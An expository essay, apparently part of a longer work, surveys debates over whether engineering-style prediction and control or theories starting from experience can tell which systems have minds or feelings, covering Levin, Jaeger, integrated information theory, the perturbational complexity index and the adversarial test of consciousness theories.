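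Atoms are a more encouraging example for realists. At the end of the nineteenth century, the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald considered them a dispensable fiction. The physicist Jean Perrin then studied tiny particles jostling in water and compared many independent ways of calculating how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains. The answers agreed closely, and Ostwald changed his mind. Similarly, if dyes, drugs and surgery all gave the same value for a setpoint stored in tissue, that would be good evidence that the setpoint is real, but not that the tissue has any richer mental states.

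### Causal emergence

A pattern could be real and still cause nothing. A car's shadow follows the car exactly, but moving the shadow wouldn't move the car. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed a way to show that higher-level patterns can be causes. They argued that a coarse description of a system can sometimes capture its causes better than a complete, detailed one, which they called causal emergence. Their measure, effective information, is how much the outcome reveals about the starting state when an experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often.

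Take an invented piece of flatworm tissue with four chemical states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, and it grows a tail. In state 4, it stays where it is and grows a head. If the experimenter starts it in each state a quarter of the time, the outcomes are spread evenly over four states, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Three-quarters of the time, knowing the starting state still leaves three possible outcomes, or log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The effective information is therefore

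2 − ¾ × 1.58 = 0.81 bits

If we now describe the tissue only as "tail" or "head" and start it in each condition half the time, "tail" always leads to "tail" and "head" to "head". The effective information is therefore 1 bit, which is higher than for the more detailed description.

The main criticism is that the experimenter's choices changed along with the description. The table gives the score for both descriptions under both sets of choices.

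| How often the experimenter uses each starting state | Four chemical states | "Tail" or "head" |
|---|---|---|
| Each chemical state a quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| "Tail" and "head" half the time each | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The coarse description scores higher only if we compare the top left of the table with the bottom right. In 2022, the philosophers Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected that the equal weighting comes from the analyst, not the system. Hoel uses it because he wants to measure what a mechanism can do, whatever states it is usually in. He and Renzo Comolatti reported in 2022 that higher levels can score better on more than a dozen measures of causation, so the effect isn't peculiar to one formula. But an analyst still has to decide which alternatives to compare, and that decision can favour one level.

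In the tissue example, someone who wants the worm to grow a tail can ignore the differences between states 1, 2 and 3. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't make "tail" a mental state, since "too cold" in a thermostat also covers countless arrangements of molecules.

### What Levin says

Levin's writing supports all three ways of filling the gap, sometimes within one essay. In *Living Things Are Not Machines*, he comes close to a definition when he explains that people who call something a machine or a mind "are really saying" that they propose to use a certain "bag of tools" on it. He treats usefulness as evidence when he says he takes seriously "the existence of goals, preferences, problem-solving skills" in cells and calls such claims "legitimate hypotheses". He treats it only as permission to use cognitive terms when he writes that cognitive and mechanical terms alike "are not making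 claims about what the system is".

Bourrat and Barron call Levin's work a prime example of goal language whose intended meaning "is not always clear". They think his 2020 essay with Dennett encourages readers to believe that cells really have goals. This surprised them, because Dennett usually justified talk of goals by what it helps people predict and explain. They warn that people who find an "as if" description useful may start to take it literally.

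Bourrat and Barron distinguish a weak claim about goals from a strong one. The weak claim is that a system has a goal, but physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything it does. The strong claim is that only the goal could explain what the system does. They accept the weak claim as a reasonable possibility for cells and animals but think the strong claim has no place in biology.

Levin says that describing a system in mental terms is not a claim about what the system is. This would answer their warning if he kept to it, but in the same essay he denies that cognitive terms are "just" metaphors and says that an engineered system may or may not have "a degree of true mind".

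A pragmatist could reconcile these passages by holding that for a description to be true is just for it to keep working in every test anyone can devise. On that view, "really has a goal" and "is always best treated as having a goal" mean the same thing. The philosopher Matthew Segall, who has interviewed Levin, understands him in a similar way, writing in Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin’s New Paradigm Biology* (2024) that Levin insists on attributing mind "in a purely instrumentalist sense". But under this position, every claim about minds must be justified by its usefulness, including Levin's more recent claims about where minds come from.

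### Jaeger's objections

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, attacked Levin's framework in a 2024 blog post called "Why TAME is lame". According to a summary in the forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*, he accuses Levin of a motte-and-bailey strategy, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim is that cells have minds and intelligence, and the safer one is that they contain control loops. Jaeger calls the framework "vacuous" because he thinks it merely gives the control loops a grander name.

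The charge of emptiness is fair for thermostats, where calling the device an agent adds almost nothing. It is less fair for gene networks, because the claim that a network can learn to associate two drugs leads to a particular experiment, which could fail. Levin advises researchers to specify every time how they plan to approach a system, and to limit each claim to a particular research effort. A writer who did this consistently would have no broader claim to retreat from, but Levin doesn't always follow his own advice.

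In the same post, Segall reports a more technical complaint from Jaeger, that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. Segall replies that the results from Levin's laboratory make the idea worth testing further. Jaeger also thinks that Levin's experiments presuppose a metaphysical view, whereas Segall thinks that Levin's instrumentalism leaves the metaphysics open.

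Jaeger later told Sheffield that if a framework produces absurd interpretations, its author should question its basic assumptions. His example was the idea that sorting algorithms, which put lists of numbers in order, think and have experiences. The title of Levin's paper on the subject, written with Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein, claims only that such algorithms show "unexpected competencies". But Levin has since cited the paper while discussing how consciousness enters the physical world, so Jaeger's description is fairly close to the direction of Levin's recent thought.

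Jaeger's argument resembles Searle's about the thermostat and has the same weakness, since what sounds absurd can still be true. But Jaeger also gives an account of what is missing in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which holds that living systems set their own goals while algorithms get theirs from outside. He explained why on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, 2026). An organism has to work constantly to stay in existence, so things can be good or bad for it. Sugar is good for a bacterium and poison is bad, but a computer can sit on a shelf for a year without losing anything it needs. On this view, successful prediction doesn't show that a system has goals of its own, because we can predict the computer too.

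Levin challenges people who draw such a line to explain why only evolution should be able to make minds. Jaeger accepts that engineers may one day build something that judges what matters to it, but says that it would then count as a living system and not a machine. So the two could agree about such an artefact but disagree about what to call it. They disagree more substantially about today's systems, because Jaeger requires a system to make and maintain itself, and Levin doesn't.

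Jaeger and Levin are closer on method than the title of the blog post suggests. On the podcast, Jaeger rejected the demand for a single decisive experiment to prove that agency is a useful concept, and said that he constructs concepts to suit his task. Levin defends his own concepts the same way. But Jaeger's task is to understand how organisms differ from machines, and a concept useful for controlling both may hide that difference.

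### Control without understanding

Jaeger also warned on Brain Inspired that scientists might replace a biological system they don't understand with a computer model they don't understand either. The model could give good predictions without helping them understand the system.

Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, makes a more detailed argument about the brain. Someone who programs in Python can ignore the computer's electronics because engineers designed the machine to keep the levels separate. Neuroscientists who compare the brain to a computer often assume that the brain has similarly separate levels. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that it must have them. He reasoned that a watchmaker is far more likely to finish a watch by building stable sub-assemblies first, and that the same holds for evolution.

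Chirimuuta doubts the comparison between brains and machines because evolution often reuses a part for a new job, and a brain cell's housekeeping may be entangled with its handling of information. Scientists long thought that glia, the many brain cells that don't fire like neurons, only supported the neurons, but that no longer seems true. She concedes that oversimplified models may be good enough for prediction and technology. She thinks comparisons with machines are useful because they present nature in terms that people understand from making things, but that they are strictly speaking false.

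If Chirimuuta is right, control is weaker evidence than it seems, because a false model can also give us control. In a 2021 paper with the roboticist Josh Bongard, Levin argued that modern machines are better models of life than old ones because they are less rigid and less neatly divided. Chirimuuta replies that this defeats the purpose of the comparison, which was helpful because people understood the machines, whereas nobody fully understands a deep neural network.

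One answer is that researchers can experiment on an artificial network much more freely than on a brain, as Chirimuuta acknowledges. Another is that her objection suggests a test. Aircraft designers can treat air as a continuous fluid because the details of its molecules don't affect the wing, and biologists can test whether the details of a tissue matter. The frog eye experiments did roughly this by using several unrelated ion channels, and the results are evidence that the voltage matters more than the particular channel. Control that still works when the details change is better evidence for a higher level than control alone, though in this case the higher level is a voltage rather than a mind.

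### A Platonic space of minds

Levin now goes well beyond saying that mental descriptions are useful. According to Footnotes2Plato's *Patterns Are Not Puppeteers* (2025), he claims that biological form and agency enter from a realm beyond physical spacetime, and that bodies are "thin user interfaces". The idea goes back to Plato, who thought that physical things were imperfect copies of eternal forms. Levin, in *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, argues roughly as follows:

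1. Anyone who keeps asking why things happen ends up with mathematical facts, such as the value of *e* (about 2.718), which no change in the constants of physics would alter.
2. People discover these facts and don't invent them, so the facts belong to a non-physical space.
3. That space may also contain active patterns, including goals and ways of behaving, which amount to kinds of minds.
4. These patterns affect bodies in the way that mathematical truths affect physics.
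5. So engineers and parents don't make minds. They make bodies through which minds enter the world.

Philosophers of mathematics have long disputed step 2, as Levin acknowledges. Step 3 is new, and he supports it with organisms his laboratory has built. Xenobots, for example, are small clusters of frog cells that can move around. Evolution never selected them for their overall shape or behaviour, and Levin thinks this shape and behaviour must come from somewhere. He told Segall that evolution gets "free gifts" from mathematics. In his example, once evolution has found two angles of a triangle, say 60 and 70 degrees, the third has to be 50.

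The triangle example shows that a mathematical truth can be part of an explanation, but not that a pattern can pursue a goal. The xenobots don't require a non-physical source either. Evolution selected the frog cells and their ability to move, and physical forces can shape a cluster of cells without any history of selection, just as they give a snowflake six arms. Levin could rightly say that the physics of snowflakes also rests on mathematics, but nobody concludes from this that a snowflake's shape comes from a mind.

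Levin's account of causation doesn't solve this problem. He says A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else, and if changing A would have changed B. He thinks Platonic patterns meet both conditions. But nobody can change a mathematical truth (step 1). Experimenters can change a body and get different behaviour, but they would expect the same result if the body produced the behaviour by itself. Levin also says that insight is relative to the observer, so the explanation we find most insightful needn't describe a separate realm.

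The claim therefore doesn't follow from the experiments. It also fits poorly with a method of judging claims by their use. In a comment on Footnotes2Plato, Nathan Sweet imagines an engineer who says that her bridge-finding algorithm searches a Platonic space where all possible bridges already exist. He asks whether this changes any prediction about which bridges the algorithm will find or how long it will take. If it doesn't, the Platonic space contributes nothing to the engineering.

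Levin wants a research programme that measures how much form and behaviour engineers get beyond the effort they put in, classifies the patterns, and finds out which bodies go with which. In *A Cure For Mind-Blindness*, he describes using living things as "a periscope" to map the Platonic realm. A map that predicted how a new organism would behave would be very valuable, but just as valuable to a biologist who considered it a map of what physical systems can do.

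The non-physical realm is so far optional by Levin's own standard. He reasons similarly about consciousness, making no strong claims about it because it is "not yet tightly impacting our experimental work". Yet he also writes that "we are the patterns", which is plainly a claim about what we are, although his earlier essay said that mental terms don't make such claims. He could resolve the inconsistency by treating Platonic space as another metaphor. Segall suggests a different compromise, based on Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy, in which forms are only possibilities and the organism's own activity selects among them.

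Even a claim about a divine or eternal order can be specific enough to be proved wrong. In 1596, the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that God had spaced the planets by fitting the cube and the other four Platonic solids between their spheres. His proposal allowed exactly six planets, so William Herschel's discovery of a seventh, Uranus, in 1781 refuted it. Levin's claim would be easier to judge if he named an organism, or a kind of behaviour, that it rules out.

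## Can either approach tell us what has feelings?

Neither approach has a test for feeling that works on every system. The most successful method draws on both. Researchers identify the brain activity that occurs when people say they are having experiences, then look for the same activity in people who can't communicate. This works well for patients with brain injuries, but becomes less reliable the less a system resembles a human being.

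### What prediction leaves out

Chalmers introduced the term "hard problem" in the 1990s. The problems he called easy include how a brain tells stimuli apart, stores memories and controls speech. They may take a century or more to solve, but researchers know a solution would describe a mechanism that does the job. The hard problem is why doing any of these jobs comes with experience, which someone could still ask after learning every mechanism.

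This is awkward for a method that judges mental terms by their usefulness. Take a flatworm that turns away from bright light. Saying that it avoids light helps a trainer, who can now use light as a punishment. Adding that the light feels unpleasant to the worm doesn't help any further, because the trainer would expect the same behaviour either way. More generally:

1. Under TAME, a mental description is justified if it improves prediction and control.
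2. Whatever a system does, a description of its sensors, memories and goals predicts it as well as one that also mentions feelings.
3. So mentioning feelings never improves prediction or control.
4. So TAME's test can't show that feelings are present, or that they are absent.

Dennett thought that once scientists had explained everything a person in pain does, says and is inclined to do, there would be no further fact about the pain. If he was right, the engineering-first approach can tell us what has feelings. Chalmers thinks such an explanation would leave out the feeling itself, which is what needs explaining. No experiment on the worm would settle which of them is right.

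### What TAME implies about experience

Levin's 2022 paper mostly sets the hard problem aside and concentrates on what systems can do, but near the end he gives some provisional views. He thinks consciousness comes in degrees because bodies change gradually. Anyone who believes in a sudden jump, he argues, should say which change in the body produces it. On his view, tissues and gene networks should have some consciousness, if very little, and a person would be made up of many conscious parts, only one of which can usually talk. There may be nothing that completely lacks consciousness, since Levin sees traces of goal-directedness even in single particles, though he thinks a rock is probably no more conscious than its particles.

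All of this follows from gradualism rather than from the regeneration experiments, so on this subject Levin argues much as philosophy-first researchers do. His argument also fits poorly with his wish to start without a default, because he takes continuity as his "null hypothesis" and leaves others to find evidence of a sharp threshold. But he openly doubts that anyone observing from outside can say anything definitive about consciousness, and he sees no rigorous way to show that any rival view is better than his.

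Levin's closest thing to experimental evidence is general anaesthesia, which makes a person's experience disappear while their cells stay healthy. He points out that general anaesthetics block gap junctions, as octanol did in the flatworms, and suggests that both disrupt a larger self by cutting communication between cells. However, doctors know what anaesthesia does to experience because patients can describe it afterwards, whereas the flatworms can't report what they experienced, if they experienced anything.

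In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) argue that sentience may occur in many materials. A function is multiply realisable if different mechanisms can carry it out. For example, brains and silicon chips both carry out computations. Learning and decision-making also seem to be multiply realisable, since researchers have found simple versions of them in slime moulds, plants and cultured neurons. No known property of neurons makes them necessary for these functions, so sentience may not need them either.

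The last step works only if sentience is a function, as learning is. Other materials could then presumably perform it. But Rouleau and Levin concede that nobody can measure sentience directly, and that a system could in principle produce the same functional results without it. Their argument therefore gives a reason not to rule out a material in advance, but no reason to think that any particular tissue feels something.

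They also want researchers to apply the same behavioural standards to every system, whatever it is made of. This is fair as a rule against prejudice, but people rely on more than behaviour when they judge that a dog is in pain. Dogs share ancestors with us and have similar pain nerves and brain structures, and we don't have that evidence for a robot that yelps.

Calling an organism "sentient" can leave open whether it has feelings, because the word is used in different ways. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a 2026 paper, defines sentience as the ability to have valenced responses, that is, to seek what is beneficial and avoid harm. A bacterium that swims away from acid is then sentient almost by definition. Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, holds that single-celled organisms sense things but are not sentient. Both accounts could describe the bacterium's movements in the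 same way and still differ on whether it is sentient.

### Explaining the properties of experience

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, proposes to work on what he calls the real problem, which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of what happens in the brain and body. He applies the engineers' aims to experience instead of behaviour. An engineer might want to predict that a driver will stop at a red light, while Seth would also like to explain why red looks the way it does and not like blue. He hopes the hard problem will fade as such explanations accumulate, just as people stopped asking for a vital spark once biologists had explained metabolism and heredity.

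An experiment by Seth's group shows how this can work. Seth thinks that perception depends on the brain's predictions about what is out there, and that some hallucinations occur when these predictions are too strong. In 2017 his group used an artificial neural network to exaggerate dog-like patterns in a film of a university campus, then showed it to volunteers in a virtual-reality headset. The volunteers reported some of the visual effects of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, but not its distortion of time. The experiment therefore produced some properties of an altered experience without others.

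Such experiments depend on people's reports of what they experience, and these reports are imperfect. Someone who wakes from surgery with nothing to report may have felt nothing, or may have felt something and forgotten it. Despite progress on particular properties of consciousness, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, still call understanding its biophysical basis "a substantial challenge".

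### A pulse and a compression algorithm

The best result of starting from human reports is the perturbational complexity index, which doctors can use on patients who don't respond to anything. It follows from the idea that during conscious experience, different parts of the brain influence one another (integration) without all doing the same thing (differentiation). Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, computed it in four steps:

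1. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a brief pulse into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and electrodes on the scalp record the response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results.
2. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It makes a table of places and moments, with a 1 wherever the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 elsewhere.
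3. A compression algorithm reads through the table and starts a new piece whenever it meets a sequence that it can't copy from what came before.
4. The researchers adjust the number of pieces for the size of the table and its proportion of 1s.

The formula is

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*L* × *H*)

where *c* is the number of pieces, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *H* is the entropy of the entries, which is 1 when half of them are 1s and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. For a large random table, the index is close to 1.

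For example, the algorithm breaks the string 0000000000000000 into two pieces, 0101010101010101 into three, and 0001101001000101 into six. A brain response that stays in one place gives mostly 0s, which compress well. A widespread but uniform response also compresses well. The index is high only if the response is both widespread and varied. One volunteer scored 0.51 when awake and 0.21 in deep sleep. A stronger pulse during sleep made much of the cortex respond, but the score rose only to 0.23.

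| Condition | Range of the index |
|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Anaesthesia with midazolam, propofol or xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in patients, who are aware but can move only their eyes | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious patients, who show inconsistent signs of awareness | 0.32–0.49 |
| Patients in a vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016), Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues then tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or later, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. The researchers chose the cut-off using these same people, which makes perfect accuracy easier. Even if they had fixed it in advance, no errors in 150 people would be compatible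 with a true error rate of up to about 2 per cent.

The benchmark included people who were dreaming and people under ketamine, an anaesthetic that can leave patients unresponsive but having vivid experiences. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) note in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that the cut-off classed both groups as conscious. A test of responsiveness would have classed them as unconscious.

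The index was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients who couldn't communicate. Sinitsyn and colleagues used the same cut-off for a new group in Moscow, and 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients were above it. The analysts didn't know the patients' diagnoses, though two members of the original team took part.

Results from patients in a vegetative state are harder to interpret. These patients show no sign of awareness, yet 9 of 43 in the first study and 4 of 11 in Moscow scored above the cut-off. They may have had experiences that they couldn't show, or the index may have been wrong. After six months, one of the four high-scoring Moscow patients had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth's outcome was unknown. The lack of improvement doesn't show that those two were unconscious, because a patient can be conscious without improving.

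A brain scan can sometimes provide more direct evidence. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity changed as a healthy volunteer's does. In a larger study in 2024, about a quarter of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands followed them in this way. Such patients are in effect reporting through their brain activity. The complexity index can also pick out patients who can't understand or follow a command, but it shows at most that they are capable of experience, not whether they are in pain.

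### Starting from experience

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the clearest case of a philosophy-first theory of consciousness. Tononi starts with axioms, which are properties he thinks every experience evidently has. He then asks what a physical system must be like to account for each one. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) lists the resulting requirements, which are shown beside the axioms in the table.

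| Axiom about experience | Requirement for a physical system |
|---|---|
| Existence: experience exists | Its parts must be able to affect things and be affected |
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | They must have these effects on one another |
| Information: it is this experience and not another | The system's state must point to a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration: it is a single whole | No division into parts may leave its causal powers intact |
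| Exclusion: it has definite contents and borders | Only the set of parts with the most integration counts |
| Composition: it has structure | Smaller groups of parts must have causes and effects of their own |

The third stage is to calculate phi, the measure of integrated information. An analyst divides the system in every possible way, replaces the severed connections with random noise, and measures how much each division weakens the system's power over its own states. Phi is the loss from the division that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it cuts. If two switches copy each other, every division weakens that power, so phi is above zero. If switch A controls switch B but B has no effect on A, cutting B's influence on A changes nothing, so phi is zero.

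IIT can explain some puzzling facts. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but people who lose it remain conscious. Tononi argues that this is because the cerebellum's circuits work largely in parallel and hardly affect one another. IIT has also had practical results. Tononi helped develop the complexity index, which grew out of the same ideas about integration and differentiation. Levin values this kind of fruitfulness, and here it came from a theory that starts with axioms. But the index isn't phi, and a doctor can use it without believing IIT.

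The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the axioms are not self-evident and others have too little content to justify the physical requirements derived from them. For example, people may agree that an experience is unified without agreeing that cutting a circuit measures that unity.

Phi is also hard to measure. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the common criticism that nobody can compute it for anything as complex as a human brain. Even for a small network, an excellent measurement can leave phi uncertain, because phi can change abruptly. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, found a network of four units in which an arbitrarily small loss of reliability in one unit cuts phi from 1.13 bits to 0.33. This needn't mean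 that the network suddenly becomes much less conscious. The current version of IIT uses phi to pick out which set of parts is conscious, and measures how conscious that set is by the integrated information in its whole structure of causes and effects. When phi drops in this network, that structure changes by only 0.02 per cent, and the set of parts stays the same.

### A conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that IIT must be wrong, because it implies that some very simple devices are more conscious than people. The discussion soon focused on a square grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Cutting a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 gates in half severs about 1,000 connections, and cutting a grid of a million by a million severs about a million. Phi, which Aaronson took as the amount of consciousness, grows roughly in proportion to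 this number, so a large enough grid exceeds the phi of a human brain, whatever that is, even if the grid does nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. He advised Aaronson to stare at a blank wall and consider how much there is in that experience, with its countless points next to and apart from one another. Areas at the back of the brain have grid-like connections, and Tononi thinks this is why space feels extended.

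Aaronson's argument, like Searle's about the thermostat, relies on a confident judgement about a simple device. Tononi can answer that a good theory may correct such judgements, as thermometers corrected sensations of heat. But thermometer readings first had to mostly match sensation and one another. IIT doesn't yet have that kind of support, because nobody has calculated phi for a human brain, where we could compare it with the person's reports.

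The idea about grids does lead to experiments on people, and *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, describes one. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the corresponding part of the brain has unusual connections. IIT implies that these connections should distort a person's experience of space, even when the neurons concerned are inactive. If volunteers report the distortion, that would support the link between connections and spatial experience in humans, but it would leave open whether a grid of logic gates has any experience.

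In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers asked what it might be like to be an even simpler device, a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. These states are much like the three beliefs that McCarthy gave his thermostat. Chalmers suggested that if experience accompanies information in general, the thermostat might have three correspondingly simple experiences, without any thought or sense of self. He offered this as speculation and supported it by imagining a series of ever simpler creatures with no obvious point at which experience stops. As with gradualism about cognition, there may still be a stopping point that isn't obvious. The window, dial, heater and ice tests would give the same results whether he was right or wrong.

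### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more general objection to IIT in 2019. It concerns networks with loops, in which a unit's output can come back and affect it, and networks without loops, in which signals only go forwards. Suppose each press of a button turns a lamp on or off. A looped circuit can do this with one switch that stores its state. Without a loop, an engineer can divide the time into ten slots and line up ten gates, one per slot. Each gate passes on the result from the gate before, and reverses it if someone pressed the button in its slot. The lamp ends up in the same state with either circuit.

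The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do.
2. For any looped network and any fixed period, there is a loop-free network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. So the two networks would say and do the same things in any experiment of that length.
4. According to IIT, the looped network can be conscious but the loop-free one can't.
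5. If we trust both sets of reports, IIT is false. If we don't, no experiment of this kind can test it.

The unfolded network is far smaller than Block's lookup machine, because a network that runs for 1,000 steps needs only about 1,000 copies of each unit. So size alone is not a reason to dismiss it, although building a copy of a human brain is far beyond present engineering.

He and colleagues built a pair of networks, one looped and one a chain, out of four noisy units. Phi is 0.28 bits for the looped network and zero for the chain, but their inputs and outputs match perfectly at the chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. One reply to Doerig and colleagues is therefore that scientists can look inside. Doing so shows which network they have,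 but they need IIT itself to conclude that the looped one is conscious.

A better reply is that scientists can compare theories among people first and leave the strange cases for later, since everyone whose reports they rely on has a looped brain. For example, they can test whether experience fades when loops in the brain stop working. If it does, they have some reason to distrust the reports of a loop-free copy, just as they distrust a recording of someone saying "I'm in pain". Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2021 that first-person experience can't rescue theories that tie experience to loops, because the copy would insist as firmly as the original that it had experiences.

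In the same year, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed that IIT shares this difficulty with any theory whose predictions about experience can vary while the reports stay the same. But if a theory's predictions can never differ from the reports, the reports can't refute it. Theories of consciousness therefore need some independent reason to trust reports in certain systems, and humans are the only systems for which nearly everyone agrees that such a reason exists.

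### Two theories and 256 people

The largest test so far compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, according to which people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to the broadcast. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

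The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Of the participants, 120 were in an MRI scanner, 102 had magnetic sensors around their heads, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | At the back of the brain, with nothing added by the front | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned. Adding prefrontal data didn't help |
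| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | Bursts when it appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither. Another measure found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

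The most direct failure for IIT was the missing synchrony, though the patients had only 12 electrodes in the relevant early visual areas. The most direct failure for the workspace theory was the missing burst when the picture disappeared, because the participants' experience clearly changed at that moment and the same electrodes had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner.

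They also acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test directly. The experiment tested claims about where in the brain that core operates, and supporters can revise those claims. Gibbons and colleagues, whose team includes supporters of both theories and plans a similar experiment on macaques and mice, have already made one revision. They now say that the workspace theory doesn't directly predict a burst when the picture disappears, because the burst should occur only if the participant notices. This correction may be sensible, but it makes the earlier failure less damaging after the fact.

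The problem, according to Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, is that rival theories often make predictions about the same few brain measurements, so a failed prediction counts against several theories at once. Of the 57 such experiments they coded, none used pleasant or unpleasant content under their main criteria, and 6 did under their most generous criteria. So we have learned very little about pain and pleasure from consciousness research, which has taught us much more about seeing faces.

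Highfield's *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026) describes a paper in *Neuron* by Owen and Melvyn Goodale, who doubt that grand theories of consciousness have been useful. The complexity index is a good counterexample. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the shared assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations.

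### Is IIT pseudoscience?

The test of the two theories also set off a public quarrel. After the first results came out in June 2023, some news reports presented IIT as a leading theory that had done well. In September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment had tested only peripheral claims, and that the core of the theory implied that inactive grids of logic gates could be conscious. They also worried about its consequences for moral debates, such as those about abortion. Chalmers, who sees many problems in IIT, thought the label was far out of proportion to them.

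In March 2025 many of the critics restated their case in *Nature Neuroscience*, arguing that a theory is unscientific if nobody can test its core claims. Tononi and colleagues replied that the two sides had different paradigms. They said that IIT starts from experience, while the critics start from what the brain does and so never explain experience.

The critics are right that no experiment has tested whether integrated information is the amount of consciousness, and the unfolding argument explains why such a test is hard to devise. But "pseudoscience" usually suggests people who avoid tests or hide failures. IIT's supporters helped design a test, agreed in advance what would count against them, and saw one of their main predictions fail in results published in *Nature*. The accusation would be more convincing if they responded to every failure by changing the theory's claims about the brain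 while leaving the axioms untouched.

### Working outward from humans

The philosophers Bayne, Nicholas Shea and Jonathan Birch have developed ways to extend tests from humans to other systems. In 2010 Shea and Bayne compared consciousness to a natural kind such as gold. People first recognised gold by its colour and weight. Once they discovered its atomic structure, they could tell that some yellow, shiny rocks weren't gold. In the same way, researchers can begin with people whose reports they trust, find several measures that go together when those people are conscious, and apply them to patients. If most of the measures agree, researchers can use them to correct the one that doesn't, even the bedside examination. In 2024 Bayne and a large group of colleagues, including Seth, proposed extending this strategy step by step to infants, animals and artificial systems.

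Birch's 2022 version for animals assumes little more than that conscious perception aids some abilities. The first step is to find these abilities in humans. One candidate is learning that a tone predicts a puff of air when there is a gap between the two, which some studies have linked to awareness of the connection. The second step is to test whether an animal, such as a bee, has a whole group of these abilities. The third step is to show the bee a stimulus under conditions that make it unconscious in humans, such as a very brief flash followed by another image. If all the abilities disappear together while simpler reactions remain, that is evidence that the bee has a similar difference between conscious and unconscious perception.

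The table compares what the methods can establish as systems become less familiar.

| System | Prediction and control | Measures based on human reports | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake humans | What they believe, want and will do | Which brain activity goes with which experience | Testable claims about brain areas and spatial experience |
| Unresponsive patients | Little, unless a scan shows them following commands | Whether the brain responds like that of someone who reports experiences | A verdict in principle, but nobody can compute phi for a brain |
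| Other animals | What they learn, avoid and work for | Whether they have abilities that go with conscious perception in humans | Comparisons of wiring |
| Gene networks, cultured tissue, computers | Whether they learn or keep to a setpoint | Numbers without a known cut-off | An exact answer for tiny networks, if the theory is true |

In their experiment on macaques and mice, Gibbons and colleagues will silence parts of the mice's prefrontal cortex and test whether other areas still carry information about a picture or sound. To interpret the results, they assume from the outset that the animals consciously perceive the picture or sound, and they cite earlier evidence for this. The experiment could therefore show which parts of a mouse's brain matter for perception, but not whether mice are conscious.

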